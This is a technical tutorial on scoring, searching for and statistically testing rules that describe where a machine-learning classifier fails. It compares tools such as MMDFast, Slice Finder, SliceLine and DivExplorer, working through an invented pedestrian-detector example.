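A search program can build thousands of candidate rules from a table of test cases, so it needs a score to rank them. The score has to weigh a region's failure rate against its size. In the invented example, Rule C ("night and rain and camera 3") has the highest failure rate but covers only 12 cases, Rule B ("night") has the lowest but covers 2,500, and Rule A ("night and rain") is between them on both. Each of the three rules ranks first under some commonly used score.

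Most scores multiply the size of the region by the difference between its outcomes and those of all cases. *Robust subgroup discovery* (2021) gives a general form that raises the number of covered cases to a power between 0 and 1. Size has no effect on the score when the power is 0, and when it is 1, doubling the size doubles the score if the difference in outcomes stays the same.

### Precision and effect size

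Precision doesn't depend on how many images a rule covers, so Rule C ranks first at 0.58. A rule like this suits someone looking for a cause. An engineer can look through its twelve images in a few minutes and may notice a scratched lens, whereas Rule A mixes that fault with everything else that goes wrong on rainy nights.

The drawback of precision is that a rule covering one failure and nothing else scores 100%, the same as a rule covering a hundred failures and nothing else. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2009) note in *On the quest for optimal rule learning heuristics* that precision leads rule learners to overly complex rules. A common remedy is to add imaginary cases to every rule before computing its precision. The Laplace estimate adds one failure and one success, which lowers Rule C only from 58.3% to 57.1%. The *m*-estimate adds *m* cases that fail at the base rate. With *m* at 100, eight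 of the imaginary cases are failures, and Rule C drops to (7 + 8)/(12 + 100), or 13.4%. Rule A then leads with 20.8% and stays first for any *m* from about 29 to about 1,160.

Precision can also serve as a cut-off. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) learns rules that predict a model's errors and discards any rule that is right less than 60% of the time on a held-out tenth of the data. That threshold is strict for a detector with a base rate of 8%, and none of the three invented rules would meet it.

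When errors vary in size, as with predicted delivery times, a score can compare average errors instead of failure rates. *Effect size* is the average error inside the region minus the average outside it, divided by the spread of errors within the two groups (the square root of the mean of their variances). If errors average 12 minutes on rural routes and 7 minutes elsewhere, with a spread of 10 minutes in both groups, the effect size is 0.5. Dividing by the spread lets a tester compare regions across models that predict different quantities. If each failure counts as 1 and each success as 0, the effect sizes are 1.27 for Rule C, 0.47 for Rule A and 0.27 for Rule B. Like precision, effect size does not reflect how many cases the region holds.

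### The F-beta score

The F-beta score combines precision with recall:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The score treats recall as β times as important as precision. Eberlein and colleagues use it to choose the rules in their rule sets, with a default β of 0.5. For Rule A, the numerator is 1.25 × 0.24 × 0.12 = 0.036 and the denominator is 0.06 + 0.12 = 0.18, so the score is 0.20. Rule B scores 0.16. Rule C scores only 0.04 because it catches fewer than 1% of the failures.

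This is a sensible way to choose a rule that flags cases for manual review, because reviewers can handle only so many false alarms, but a rule that flags almost nothing isn't worth installing. The ranking depends heavily on β, though. Rule A ranks first only when β is between about 0.15 and 0.70. When β is 1, the most familiar setting, Rule B scores 0.21 and Rule A scores 0.16. A tester who reports an F-score should therefore explain why they gave recall that weight.

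### Weighted relative accuracy

The most popular score in subgroup discovery is *weighted relative accuracy*:

WRAcc = support × (precision − base rate)

*Using Constraints to Discover Sparse and Alternative Subgroup Descriptions* (2024) describes the two factors as the subgroup's generality and its relative accuracy. Rule B scores 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015, Rule A scores 0.0064, and Rule C scores 0.0006.

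Weighted relative accuracy is the number of failures in excess of the base rate, divided by the total number of cases. At the base rate, the 2,500 night cases would contain 200 failures. They contain 350, which is 150 too many, and 150 out of 10,000 cases is 0.015. Rule A has 64 excess failures and Rule C has about 6. The measure therefore suits a team that wants to reduce the total number of failures. It is less helpful for deciding what to repair, because the score for "night" does not reflect that 64 of the 150 excess failures occur on rainy nights, which make up only 16% of the night cases.

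Klösgen's family of scores raises support to a power ω before multiplying, which makes the weight of size adjustable. Setting ω to 1 gives weighted relative accuracy. With ω at 0.5, Rule A ranks first with 0.032 and Rule B second with 0.030. Wrobel suggested ω = 2, which favours large groups even more than weighted relative accuracy does.

Janssen and Fürnkranz tuned five adjustable scores inside a simple rule learner on 27 datasets and checked the results on 30 others. The best ω was about 0.43 and the best β about 0.5, and both settings put Rule A first in the invented example. Weighted relative accuracy produced rules that were too general. It gives equal weight to the share of positive cases a rule covers and the share of negative cases it covers, while the best setting gave the negative share nearly twice the weight of the positive share.

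But they measured how accurately whole rule sets classify new cases, not how well single rules describe failures. They suspect that narrow rules did well because later rules can cover cases that earlier ones miss. The same reason favors narrow rules for a tester who will accept a list of ten, but only weakly for someone who wants one sentence to put in a user manual.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

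*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the mix of outcomes in a region departs from the mix over all cases. For each case in the region, one divides the frequency of its outcome in the region by the frequency of that outcome overall, takes the logarithm, and then averages the results. If the two mixes are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. With only failures and successes, precision *p* and base rate *b*, the formula is

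KL = *p* log₂(*p*/*b*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*))

Rule A's divergence is 0.38 − 0.21 = 0.17. Multiplying divergence by support gives the support-weighted divergence, which is 0.0068 for Rule A, 0.0073 for Rule B and 0.0014 for Rule C.

For a plain failure column, this score offers little that simpler ones do not. Manuel Proenca favours it partly because it also works for numeric outcomes and outcomes with many categories. It can also detect a change in spread. The delivery-time model's errors, for example, had the same average on rural routes as elsewhere but varied much more. Weighted relative accuracy compares averages, so it would be zero for the rural routes. If the rural and overall errors both followed bell curves, and the rural spread were twice the overall spread, the divergence would be 1.16.

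Divergence also gives high scores to regions where the system does unusually well, so a tester who uses it to find failures has to discard regions whose failure rate is below the base rate. For example, if 2,500 of the daytime cases contained no failures, their support-weighted divergence would be 0.030, four times that of Rule B.

| Score | C: 12 cases | A: 400 cases | B: 2,500 cases | Highest |
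|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.14 | C |
| Effect size | 1.27 | 0.47 | 0.27 | C |
| F-beta, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 | A |
| Klösgen, ω = 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.032 | 0.030 | A |
| Weighted relative accuracy | 0.0006 | 0.0064 | 0.015 | B |
| Support-weighted KL divergence | 0.0014 | 0.0068 | 0.0073 | B |

### Putting a price on harm

In *An Analysis of Rule Evaluation Metrics*, Fürnkranz and Flach (2003) found that each score then in common use ranks rules in the same order as one of two basic types. One type is precision, which they associate with unknown costs. The other is the number of positive cases a rule covers minus the number of negative cases, with each count multiplied by a cost. It suits a user who knows the costs or is willing to assume them. Lavrač and colleagues also observe that classification and subgroup discovery are both forms of cost-sensitive classification.

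For a rule that sends cases to manual review, the costs are easy to write down. Let catching one failure be worth *v* reviews. The net value of a rule is then

*v* × failures covered − cases covered

If *v* is 10, Rule B is worth 3,500 − 2,500 = 1,000 reviews, Rule A 560 and Rule C 58. If *v* is 5, Rule A is worth 80 reviews and Rule C 23, while Rule B loses 750. Rule B is worth more than Rule A when *v* is above about 8.3, because adding the dry nights takes 2,100 more reviews and finds 254 more failures. Above about 16.7, reviewing every case is worth more than using any of the three rules.

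Weighted relative accuracy implicitly sets *v* to 12.5, which is 1 divided by the base rate, because it ranks rules exactly as the net value does at that setting. Fürnkranz and Flach derive the same result in terms of false alarms, with one covered failure offsetting as many covered successes as there are successes per failure in the data, here 11.5. Both figures depend only on the base rate, not on anything about pedestrians or reviewers. If someone added easy daytime cases to the test set until the base rate fell to 4%, the implied weight of a missed failure would double to 25 reviews.

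When some failures are more harmful than others, the tester can add up harm instead of counting failures. If 20 of the 96 misses under Rule A involve a person in the vehicle's path, and each of these counts as 10 units of harm while every other miss counts as 1, the rule covers 276 units. The weights are a judgement about safety, so readers of the ranking should be able to see them.

Domain experts may still prefer a rule that would not rank first under any cost ratio. *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011) describes a search for groups at risk of coronary heart disease in the records of 238 patients in Zagreb. Its score divides the number of sick patients a rule covers by the number of healthy ones plus a constant *g*, and a larger *g* yields more general rules. This score ranks rules exactly as F-beta does when *g* equals β² times the number of positive cases. The program ran with values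 of *g* from 0.5 to 100, and a medical expert chose five rules from the output.

None of the five rules had the best trade-off between covering sick patients and excluding healthy ones, although all came close. One of the best-scoring rules based on laboratory results had five conditions, including ones on uric acid, glucose and fibrinogen. The expert preferred rules with at most three conditions that made medical sense together and used cheap tests. A tester looking for failure rules can likewise use the score to produce a shortlist, and someone who knows the system can then choose from it.

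### Fixing a minimum support

A tester who cannot say how to weigh failure rate against region size may still be able to say how large a region must be to be worth attention. The search is then for the most deviating region with at least that support. Of the three invented rules, Rule A has the highest failure rate among those that meet a 1% minimum, and Rule B among those that meet a 10% minimum. The minimum can come from practical needs, such as having enough cases to retrain the detector or run a follow-up study.

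Yang and colleagues proved what form the most deviating region takes for any minimum support when KL divergence measures the deviation. They assume that the input space divides into finitely many atoms, and that the outcome has the same distribution everywhere within an atom. Without a minimum support, the most deviating region is a single atom, because combining two atoms never gives a higher divergence than the more extreme atom has alone. With a minimum, the region is a union of whole atoms plus at most part of one other.

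To see why one partial piece is enough, suppose a region contains part of piece X and part of piece Y. Swapping cases from X for the same number from Y, or the reverse, keeps the region's size fixed and moves its mix of outcomes along a straight line. Divergence is convex, so it is highest at one of the line's two ends, where at least one of the pieces is completely inside or completely outside the region. Repeating this with any remaining pair of partial pieces leaves at most one.

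If we ignore the cameras, the invented example divides into three pieces: 400 rainy night cases (24% failures), 2,100 dry night cases (12.1%) and 7,500 daytime cases (6%). With a minimum support of 10%, the region with the highest failure rate consists of all 400 rainy night cases and any 600 of the dry night cases. Its failure rate is about 16.9%, compared with 14% for "night". When the outcome is either failure or success, a tester who knows the pieces can find such a region by adding them from the highest failure rate down until the region is large enough. For outcomes in general, choosing the best set of whole pieces is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

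Their program, AtomSD, therefore estimates the pieces with a decision tree, then adds, removes and trims them step by step for as long as the divergence rises and the region stays large enough. Yang and colleagues compared it with four other methods on 19 datasets, with minimum region sizes of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 300 training cases, and measured divergence on held-out data. AtomSD had the highest divergence in 78 of the 95 combinations of dataset and minimum size, and an average rank of 1.25.

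Part of that lead comes from how the comparison was set up. The other methods ran with their default settings, which do not target a particular group size, and they scored zero whenever none of their groups was large enough. At a minimum of 150 cases, one of them, RSD, already had no valid group on most of the datasets. At a minimum of 50, AtomSD was best on 14 of the 19 datasets. A further experiment rebuilt the other methods' groups from the learned pieces. The median change in divergence was positive for all four methods at every minimum size, which is better evidence that using whole pieces helps. All the datasets had numeric outcomes, so the experiments do not test AtomSD on outcomes recorded as failure or success, although the theorem covers that case.

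### Small samples and long unions

Yang and colleagues also ran a simulation to show that multiplying by support does not make an unreliable estimate reliable. They drew one group, with 8% support, from a distribution that differed from the background, and a second, with 15% support, from the background itself, so the second group's true divergence was zero. With 30 cases from the first group and 57 from the second, the second had the higher support-weighted divergence in more than 20% of 300 repetitions. Small samples make the estimated divergence fluctuate, and the second group's larger weight magnified its fluctuations.

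In this simulation, the program had to estimate the whole distribution of a numeric outcome, which takes more data than estimating one failure rate. But a failure rate estimated from a dozen cases is still unreliable. When the team recomputed divergences on resampled data in a separate check, the estimates were very unstable for groups with fewer than 50 training cases. Measuring divergences on held-out data did not fix this, because it removes the bias from choosing and scoring a group on the same cases but not the random variation. A minimum support should therefore be set as a number of cases as well as a percentage, since 4% of a test set of 200 is only eight cases.

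The theorem doesn't help here either, because it applies to populations, where the pieces and their outcome distributions are known exactly. A program working from data has to estimate both, and the piece that looks worst may look that way only by chance. If the tree had split off camera 3 on rainy nights, those 12 cases would have become the piece that deviated most.

Unions are also harder to read than single rules. Each piece that AtomSD learns is a list of conditions, so a region made of six pieces is six rules joined by "or". The partial piece is also hard to interpret. In the example, any 600 of the dry night cases would do equally well, so the condition that selects them, perhaps "before 10 p.m.", would have no connection with failure, yet a reader would look for one. Yang and colleagues did not measure readability, but they did test AtomSD restricted to a single piece, which one rule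 can describe. This version was still best on 10 of the 19 datasets, compared with 5 for RSD.

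## Searching for rules

A table with 20 features of five values each allows 100 rules with one condition, 4,750 with two, 142,500 with three and about three million with four. Greedy methods test only a small fraction of these, because they build longer rules from the short ones that score best. Exhaustive methods search all rules up to a chosen length, skipping only those that cannot qualify.

### Covering with beam search

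The tool of Cito and colleagues is called MMD, for Machine Learning Model Diagnosis. It uses *covering*: the program finds one good rule, sets aside the cases that the rule covers, and looks for the next rule among the rest. Buchwinkler, in *Explaining Mispredictions of Machine Learning Models with Influential Input Features*, a master's thesis that builds on MMD, describes the procedure, which goes roughly as follows:

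1. Run the model on cases with known answers and mark each output as right or wrong.
2. Build the conditions. A feature with categories gets "equals" and "does not equal" for each category. A numerical feature gets "at most" and "more than" at cut points that divide the cases into equally large groups.
3. Score the single conditions and keep the best few. This shortlist is the *beam*.
4. Add a condition to a rule in the beam. If the longer rule scores higher than the worst rule in the beam, it takes that rule's place. Continue until nothing improves.
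5. Add the best rule to the rule set, remove the cases it covers, and return to step 3 until the rule set covers the desired share of the errors.

The score is a weighted sum of precision, recall and rule length, with most weight on precision. Because length counts against a rule set, MMD sometimes stops before it reaches the desired share.

Extending a beam of five rules by one condition takes fewer than 500 tests in the 20-feature table, while testing all pairs of conditions takes 4,750. MMD is still slow because it builds conditions for every feature and repeats the search for every rule. It took 54 seconds of computing time on data from 300 heart patients and 38 minutes on about 40,000 commits in Ruby projects.

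Covering also makes each rule depend on the ones before it. In the invented example, once "night and rain" is in the rule set, covering removes its 400 cases from the table. "Night" then covers 2,100 cases with a failure rate of 12.1%, compared with 14% for all night cases. Anyone quoting a single rule should therefore recompute its figures on the full data. A region that mostly overlaps an earlier rule may never appear in the rule set, because too few of its failures are left.

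### Shallow decision trees

MMDFast, the tool that Eberlein and colleagues developed from MMD, keeps the covering loop. It discards most of the features and replaces the beam search with small decision trees:

1. Mark each output as right or wrong, as before.
2. Train a random forest, which is a large group of decision trees that vote, to predict which cases the model gets wrong. Keep the three features that contribute most to separating errors from correct outputs.
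3. Fit one decision tree of depth two to the cases that no rule covers yet. Each path through the tree is a rule with at most two conditions, so the tree yields up to four rules.
4. Add the rule with the highest F-beta score (β = 0.5) to the rule set.
5. Remove the cases it covers and return to step 3 until the rule set covers 60% of the errors.

Suppose the tree for the invented detector splits on night and then on rain. "Night and rain" has an F-beta score of 0.20, "night and dry" 0.14 and "day" 0.07, so the program takes "night and rain" first. If it takes "night and dry" next, the two rules cover 350 failures, or 43.75%. To reach 60%, it has to cover another 130 failures in the daytime, when only 6% of the cases fail. Unless some other feature picks out daytime cases that fail more often, the third rule will have a failure rate below the base rate. A tester should therefore check the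 precision after each added rule, and lower the 60% target if the later rules are poor.

The method can also go wrong in choosing features, because MMDFast's importance measure favours those with many distinct values. Eberlein and colleagues found that SHAP, a more elaborate measure, was slightly better but too slow. In Buchwinkler's tests, choosing features with SHAP and then building rules took longer than building rules from all the features.

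### The MMDFast experiment

Eberlein and colleagues compared the two tools on 11 datasets, with random forests as the models under test. They divided each dataset into five parts, used each part once as the test set, and repeated this five times with different random divisions, which gave 25 runs per dataset. The table shows the medians. F1 is the F-beta score with β = 1, and computing times are in seconds.

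| Dataset | Cases | Features | F1, MMD | F1, MMDFast | Precision, MMDFast | Recall, MMDFast | Time, MMD | Time, MMDFast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 6,797 | 20 | 0.459 | 0.486 | 0.385 | 0.643 | 791 | 1.5 |
| Bug reports | 1,481 | 21 | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.278 | 0.665 | 352 | 1.0 |
| Heart failure | 300 | 13 | 0.600 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.652 | 54 | 0.4 |
| Hotel bookings | 7,135 | 59 | 0.319 | 0.329 | 0.203 | 0.850 | 237 | 1.6 |
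| Job changes | 5,748 | 13 | 0.418 | 0.435 | 0.322 | 0.687 | 144 | 1.3 |
| Spam | 9,000 | 100 | 0.472 | 0.499 | 0.355 | 0.835 | 635 | 12.4 |
| Water quality | 5,940 | 9 | 0.498 | 0.522 | 0.403 | 0.821 | 94 | 0.5 |
| Merge conflicts, Java | 26,699 | 28 | 0.246 | 0.424 | 0.300 | 0.694 | 2,098 | 1.5 |
| Merge conflicts, PHP | 49,453 | 28 | 0.226 | 0.438 | 0.326 | 0.664 | 1,877 | 1.7 |
| Merge conflicts, Python | 50,342 | 28 | 0.251 | 0.451 | 0.344 | 0.624 | 1,944 | 1.6 |
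| Merge conflicts, Ruby | 40,129 | 28 | 0.233 | 0.456 | 0.349 | 0.625 | 2,277 | 1.4 |

MMDFast had the higher F1 on 10 of the 11 datasets, and all ten differences were statistically significant. On the Ruby data, F1 rose from 0.233 to 0.456 while the time fell from 2,277 seconds to 1.4. The large gains all come from the four merge-conflict datasets, which share one task and one set of features. On the other six datasets where F1 rose, the gain was only 0.01 to 0.05. The tests somewhat overstate the significance, because the 25 runs reuse the same cases and so are not independent.

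Most of the improvement comes from replacing the beam search with trees. When the team kept MMD but gave it only the three selected features, it ran 1.5 to 9.8 times faster, and its F1 stayed about the same on most datasets. On the Ruby data, this cut the time to 432 seconds and left F1 at 0.233.

Precision ranged from 0.203 to 0.577. On every dataset except heart failure, the model was right about most of the cases that the rules flagged. One rule for hotel bookings, "lead time above 7.5 and at most 228.5" days, covered 85% of the errors, but only about one in five of the bookings it flagged was an error. Because its range runs from about a week to more than seven months ahead, the rule does little to help an engineer decide where to look.

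A rule set can also get a respectable F1 by flagging nearly everything. If a model is wrong in one case out of three, flagging every case gives a precision of 0.33, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. MMDFast had about the same F1 on the spam and water data. Buchwinkler therefore also measured specificity, the share of correct outputs that the rules leave unflagged. On the spam data, an earlier version of the tree method had about the same F-score as MMD but a much lower specificity. Testers who report F1 for a rule set should also report the share of cases it flags.

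The paper does not make clear which cases supplied the errors in the main experiment. It describes building the rules on the training set and scoring them on the test set, and mentions no further division. Read literally, this means the errors came from cases the model had learned from. A random forest with default settings gets nearly all of those right, so there would have been few errors to describe. The good test results make it more likely that the errors came from held-out data, but the paper does not confirm this. The thesis did label errors on held-out data, the 30% of cases the model had not seen, but then scored the rules on those same cases. Someone applying the method needs three separate sets of cases: one to train the model, one to find the rules and one to check them.

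### What a greedy search can miss

Greedy methods choose a rule's first condition by how well it does alone or, with a beam, keep a few conditions that do well alone. This fails when two features matter only in combination. Suppose a detector tends to miss pedestrians whose clothes match the background, and a test with 400 pedestrians gives these results:

| | Dark background | Light background |
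|---|---|---|
| Dark clothes | 20 missed of 100 | 4 missed of 100 |
| Light clothes | 4 missed of 100 | 20 missed of 100 |

The overall failure rate is 12%. "Dark clothes" covers 200 pedestrians and 24 failures, which is also 12%, and the same is true of "light clothes", "dark background" and "light background". None of the four conditions stands out on its own, but "dark clothes and dark background" has a failure rate of 20%.

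We can add an irrelevant feature, the half of the picture in which each pedestrian appears. By chance, the detector misses 27 of the 200 pedestrians in the left half and 21 of the 200 in the right half. A decision tree splits on this feature first, since no other single split separates failures from successes at all. If the four combinations of clothes and background are spread evenly over both halves, the tree faces the same problem within each half. With a depth of two, it can split each half only once more, but it needs two splits to find the pair.

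A beam search finds the pair only if one of the four useful conditions stays in the beam. If there are many irrelevant features, about half of the conditions on them will have failure rates above 12% by chance, and these push the useful ones out of the beam. A wider beam helps, but the tester cannot tell from the output whether the beam was wide enough.

MMDFast's feature selection gives some protection against discarding features that are useful mainly in combination. The trees in a random forest are deep, and each split considers only a random selection of the features, so some trees will happen to split on clothes and then gain a lot from splitting on background. Both features may then survive the selection. However, the small tree that produces the rules still chooses its first split by what that split achieves alone.

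Real data are rarely balanced this exactly. If dark clothes alone raised the failure rate even slightly, a greedy search with enough cases could start with that condition. Testing every pair of conditions works without such an effect, and the computation is often feasible.

### Searching level by level

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, present Slice Finder, which offers a decision tree and a more thorough search. The thorough search starts with single conditions and lengthens the rules one condition at a time:

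1. Divide numerical features into ranges, and put rare categories together under "other".
2. Compute the effect size of every rule with one condition. Rules that reach a chosen threshold become candidates.
3. Test the candidates for statistical significance, largest first, with a correction for the number of tests. Report those that pass.
4. Add one condition to each rule that failed step 2 or step 3, but drop any new rule that lies inside a rule already reported.
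5. Repeat with the longer rules until the list has the requested length or no rules are left.

This search finds the pair "dark clothes and dark background." "Dark clothes" alone is unremarkable, so the program extends it and tests the results, including this pair.

However, Slice Finder can miss a severe problem inside a mild one. In the invented example, the effect sizes are 0.27 for "night", 0.47 for "night and rain" and 1.27 for "night and rain and camera 3". With the threshold at 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, the program rejects "night", reports "night and rain" and never tests camera 3 on rainy nights. With the threshold at 0.25, it reports "night" and stops there. A tester should therefore run the search at several thresholds, and the tool has a slider for this.

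Chung and colleagues compared the two searches by choosing groups at random and reversing the correct answers for about half the cases in them. On artificial data, the level-by-level search located these groups more accurately than the tree, partly because a tree divides the cases into separate groups and so cannot find overlapping ones. On 984 credit card transactions, the tree found only seven weak groups before its branches became too small to split. The tree's second rule for a census dataset had four conditions and covered seven people.

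Sampling saved much of the computation. With 1/128 of the census data, roughly 230 people, both searches still scored 0.88 for agreement with their results on the full data, where 1 is perfect. These experiments did not include the significance tests, and the tool looks for large groups, which are the easiest to find in a small sample.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder's stopping rule can hide the groups with the largest errors. Their program instead finds the *K* rules with the highest scores, guaranteed. When each case is simply a failure or a success, the score is

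α × (lift − 1) − (1 − α) × (1/support − 1)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the failure rate against size. In most of their experiments α was 0.95 and a rule had to cover at least 1% of the cases. With these settings, Rule A ("night and rain") scores 0.70 and Rule B ("night") scores 0.56, while Rule C is too small to qualify.

The choice of α needs care because the search returns only rules with positive scores. Rule A's score is positive only if α is above about 0.92, and Rule B's only if it is above 0.8. The Python library's default is 0.6, according to the documentation of SliceLine's *Slicefinder*. At that value both rules have negative scores, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the detector has no weak regions.

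The search avoids testing most rules by calculating the highest score they could have. A longer rule covers no more cases, and no more failures, than any shorter rule it contains. Suppose that "snow" covers 200 of the 10,000 cases and 20 failures. Any longer rule that includes "snow" covers between 100 and 200 cases and at most 20 failures. These longer rules can score at most −2.2, so the program can discard them all without counting the cases each one covers.

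For "dark clothes" the same calculation leads to the opposite decision. The rule itself scores −0.05, but its 24 failures might all lie within 32 of its cases, the smallest group the program would accept. A longer rule could then score as much as 4.4, so the search continues and finds "dark clothes and dark background", with a score of 0.48. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Divide numerical features into ranges, and count the cases and failures for every single condition. Discard conditions that cover too few cases or no failures.
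2. Combine rules that differ in only one condition into rules that are one condition longer, and remove duplicates.
3. For each new rule, take the smallest number of cases and the smallest number of failures among the shorter rules it contains. From these, compute the highest score it could have.
4. Discard the rule if it must be too small, if its highest possible score is not positive or does not beat the *K*th best score so far, or if the search has already discarded a shorter rule it contains.
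5. Count the cases and failures for the remaining rules, update the list of the *K* best, and return to step 2.

The counting is fast because it is done by matrix multiplication. One matrix has a row for each case, with a 1 for every condition the case satisfies. The other marks the conditions in each candidate rule the same way. Their product shows how many of a rule's conditions each case satisfies. For the rule "night and rain", a dry night gets a 1 and a rainy night gets a 2, so the rule covers the cases with a 2.

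On census data with 32,561 people and 14 features, the search never took more than 68 seconds, even without a limit on rule length. On three larger datasets, the search needed a limit of three or four conditions per rule because many features were correlated. If "married", "husband" and "male" describe nearly the same people, combining them hardly shrinks the group, so the minimum group size removes few combinations. Lowering the minimum group size can also make the search more than ten times slower.

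A large number of possible conditions is less of a problem. In a set of 192 million advertising records, only 209 of the almost 76 million possible conditions covered enough records. On 12 worker machines, the search reached rules with six conditions in under 45 minutes.

The guarantee holds only for the chosen score, ranges, minimum size and maximum length. Each condition refers to a single range, so the program cannot form "lines added > 23" if the values above 23 span several ranges. A tester can get around this by adding that condition to the table as a yes-or-no feature.

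### Frequent-pattern mining

Shops use frequent-pattern mining to find products that customers often buy together. It relies on the fact that a combination can be frequent only if every part of it is frequent. If few baskets contain saffron, the program need not count those with saffron and rice. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, use the same idea in DivExplorer, a tool that examines a classifier's error rates:

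1. Choose an error rate. For false alarms, only cases whose true answer is negative count towards the rate.
2. Divide numerical features into ranges and set a minimum support.
3. List every combination of conditions that reaches the minimum support, and count the errors in each.
4. Subtract the overall error rate from the rate in each combination. The result is the combination's *divergence*.
5. Sort the combinations by divergence.

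DivExplorer discards a combination of conditions only if it is too rare. Divergence can rise or fall with each added condition, so a group's divergence is a poor guide to that of its subgroups. Pastor and colleagues illustrate this with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will commit another offence. In their data, COMPAS had labelled 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high-risk. The rate was 15.0% among African-American men, and within that group it was 26.7% for those with more than three prior offences and 9.7% for those with none.

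A search that stopped at "African-American and male" would have missed both the much higher rate and the nearly normal one. Pastor and colleagues call a condition *corrective* if it brings the rate back towards the average, as "no prior offences" does here. Corrective conditions help narrow down a problem, but a program that keeps only the worst groups would discard them.

They report that listing every combination above the support threshold typically takes seconds. Reading the list takes more work, because many of the combinations are near-copies. The Python package DivExplorer has an option that drops a combination if a shorter one inside it has almost the same divergence.

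A group can meet the minimum support and still have too few relevant cases to estimate an error rate reliably. Support counts all cases in the group, but the false-alarm rate uses only the truly negative ones. If 95 of a group's 100 cases are truly positive, its false-alarm rate depends on only five cases. The tester should check each group's support and the number of cases used to calculate its error rate.

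A tester can split a range without hiding its divergence, as long as the parts contain enough cases. A group's divergence is a weighted average of the divergences of its parts, so at least one part diverges as much as the whole or more. In the COMPAS data, splitting "more than three prior offences" into "four to seven" and "more than seven" revealed a higher false-alarm rate in the second group. But narrower ranges contain fewer cases, and a part that falls below the minimum support disappears from the results.

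### Choosing a method

Testing every pair of conditions is usually practical with up to about 100 features. The merge-conflict data have 28 features, which at ten ranges each give 280 conditions and 37,800 pairs. Checking every pair against 50,000 commits takes about two billion simple checks. A modern computer does this in seconds, so a greedy search saves little time unless the rules need more than two conditions.

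SliceLine and DivExplorer can each search for rules with three or four conditions across a few dozen features and millions of cases, if the minimum support is high enough. Removing near-duplicate features, such as "husband" beside "married" and "male", often saves more time than using a faster computer. DivExplorer suits an audit of one kind of error, and SliceLine suits a search for a short list of the worst regions.

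When there are hundreds or thousands of features, such as the numbers inside a neural network, a tester may have to search only some of them. A random forest can choose the features, as in MMDFast, but keeping 20 and testing all pairs is safer than keeping three and fitting a small tree. Trees are still useful for finding cut points in numerical features. A tester can use these cut points to create yes-or-no features for an exhaustive search.

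Covering methods are the natural choice for a single warning system because they build a rule set that catches a chosen share of the errors. They are less suitable for listing separate faults because each rule describes only the errors that earlier rules did not cover.

With a few hundred cases, computing time hardly matters, but the data cannot support long rules. It is better to use only one or two conditions and require each rule to cover several dozen cases. With millions of cases, the tester can search a sample and check the results on the rest. That check matters even more after an exhaustive search, which tests far more rules than a greedy search.

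## Testing whether a failure region is real

A search returns its highest-scoring rules even if failures are unrelated to every feature in the table. Hämäläinen and Webb (2018), in *A tutorial on statistically sound pattern discovery*, define false discoveries as patterns that hold in the sample but not in the population it came from. They arise because failure rates in small groups vary a lot by chance, and a search tends to select the groups where chance has raised the rate.

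### How far a failure rate can stray

Suppose the invented detector fails on 8% of camera 3's images on rainy nights, just as it does overall. A sample of 12 such images would contain about one failure on average, but one sample in four would contain two or more, a failure rate of at least 17%. With 400 images, about 95 samples in 100 would give a rate between 5% and 11%.

A *confidence interval* turns this variation into a range of plausible true rates. The simplest formula is *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of cases. It breaks down if every case has the same outcome, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero and the interval shrinks to a point. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. It contains every true rate *r* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error computed from *r* instead of *p*:

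|*p* − *r*| ≤ 1.96√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

Solving for *r*, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two limits

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Over many samples, about 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

Accuracy measured on a small group needs a confidence interval. In *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts which patients will not respond to the drug infliximab. In the validation data, it was right for all four patients aged 40 or over and for 80.3% of the 71 patients aged 16 to 40. The 95% Wilson interval for the older group runs from 1/(1 + 1.96²/4), or about 0.51, to 1. For the younger group it runs from 0.70 to 0.88, so the data do not show which group the model predicts more accurately. Jiang and colleagues give no interval for these accuracies,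 but they warn against drawing conclusions from groups this small.

In the invented example, the 95% interval is 13% to 15% for Rule B ("night"), 20% to 28% for Rule A ("night and rain") and 32% to 81% for Rule C ("night and rain and camera 3"). The 95% applies only to a group chosen before looking at the failures, and Rule C came from a search that used them. Rule C may therefore be less reliable than its interval suggests, even though the low end is four times the base rate.

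### Correcting for the number of rules

A rule's *p-value* is the probability that a group of the same size would contain at least as many failures as the rule's group does, if its true failure rate were the base rate. Rule C covers 12 cases, seven of them failures. At a base rate of 8%, the probability of seven or more failures in 12 cases is 0.000012, which is Rule C's p-value. Taken alone, this would be overwhelming evidence that Rule C's true failure rate is above the base rate.

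With 40 possible conditions, however, there are 40 rules with one condition, 780 with two and 9,880 with three, or 10,700 in all. If failures were unrelated to every feature, up to 535 of these rules could still have a p-value below 0.05. Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false discovery.

The *Bonferroni correction* multiplies each p-value by the number of rules. If a tester accepts only rules whose corrected value is below 0.05, the chance of accepting even one false rule is at most 5%, however much the rules overlap. Rule C's corrected value is about 0.12, so it fails. Rule A's p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²², so it easily passes even after being multiplied by 10,700. The tester must count every rule that the search could have returned, not just those it displayed. If the tester tries three sets of cut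 points and keeps the best, the count must include the rules from all three.

*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee and is never stricter. It sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by 10,700, the next by 10,699, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. With so many rules, the gain is tiny. Rule C would pass only if about 6,400 other rules had smaller p-values and passed first.

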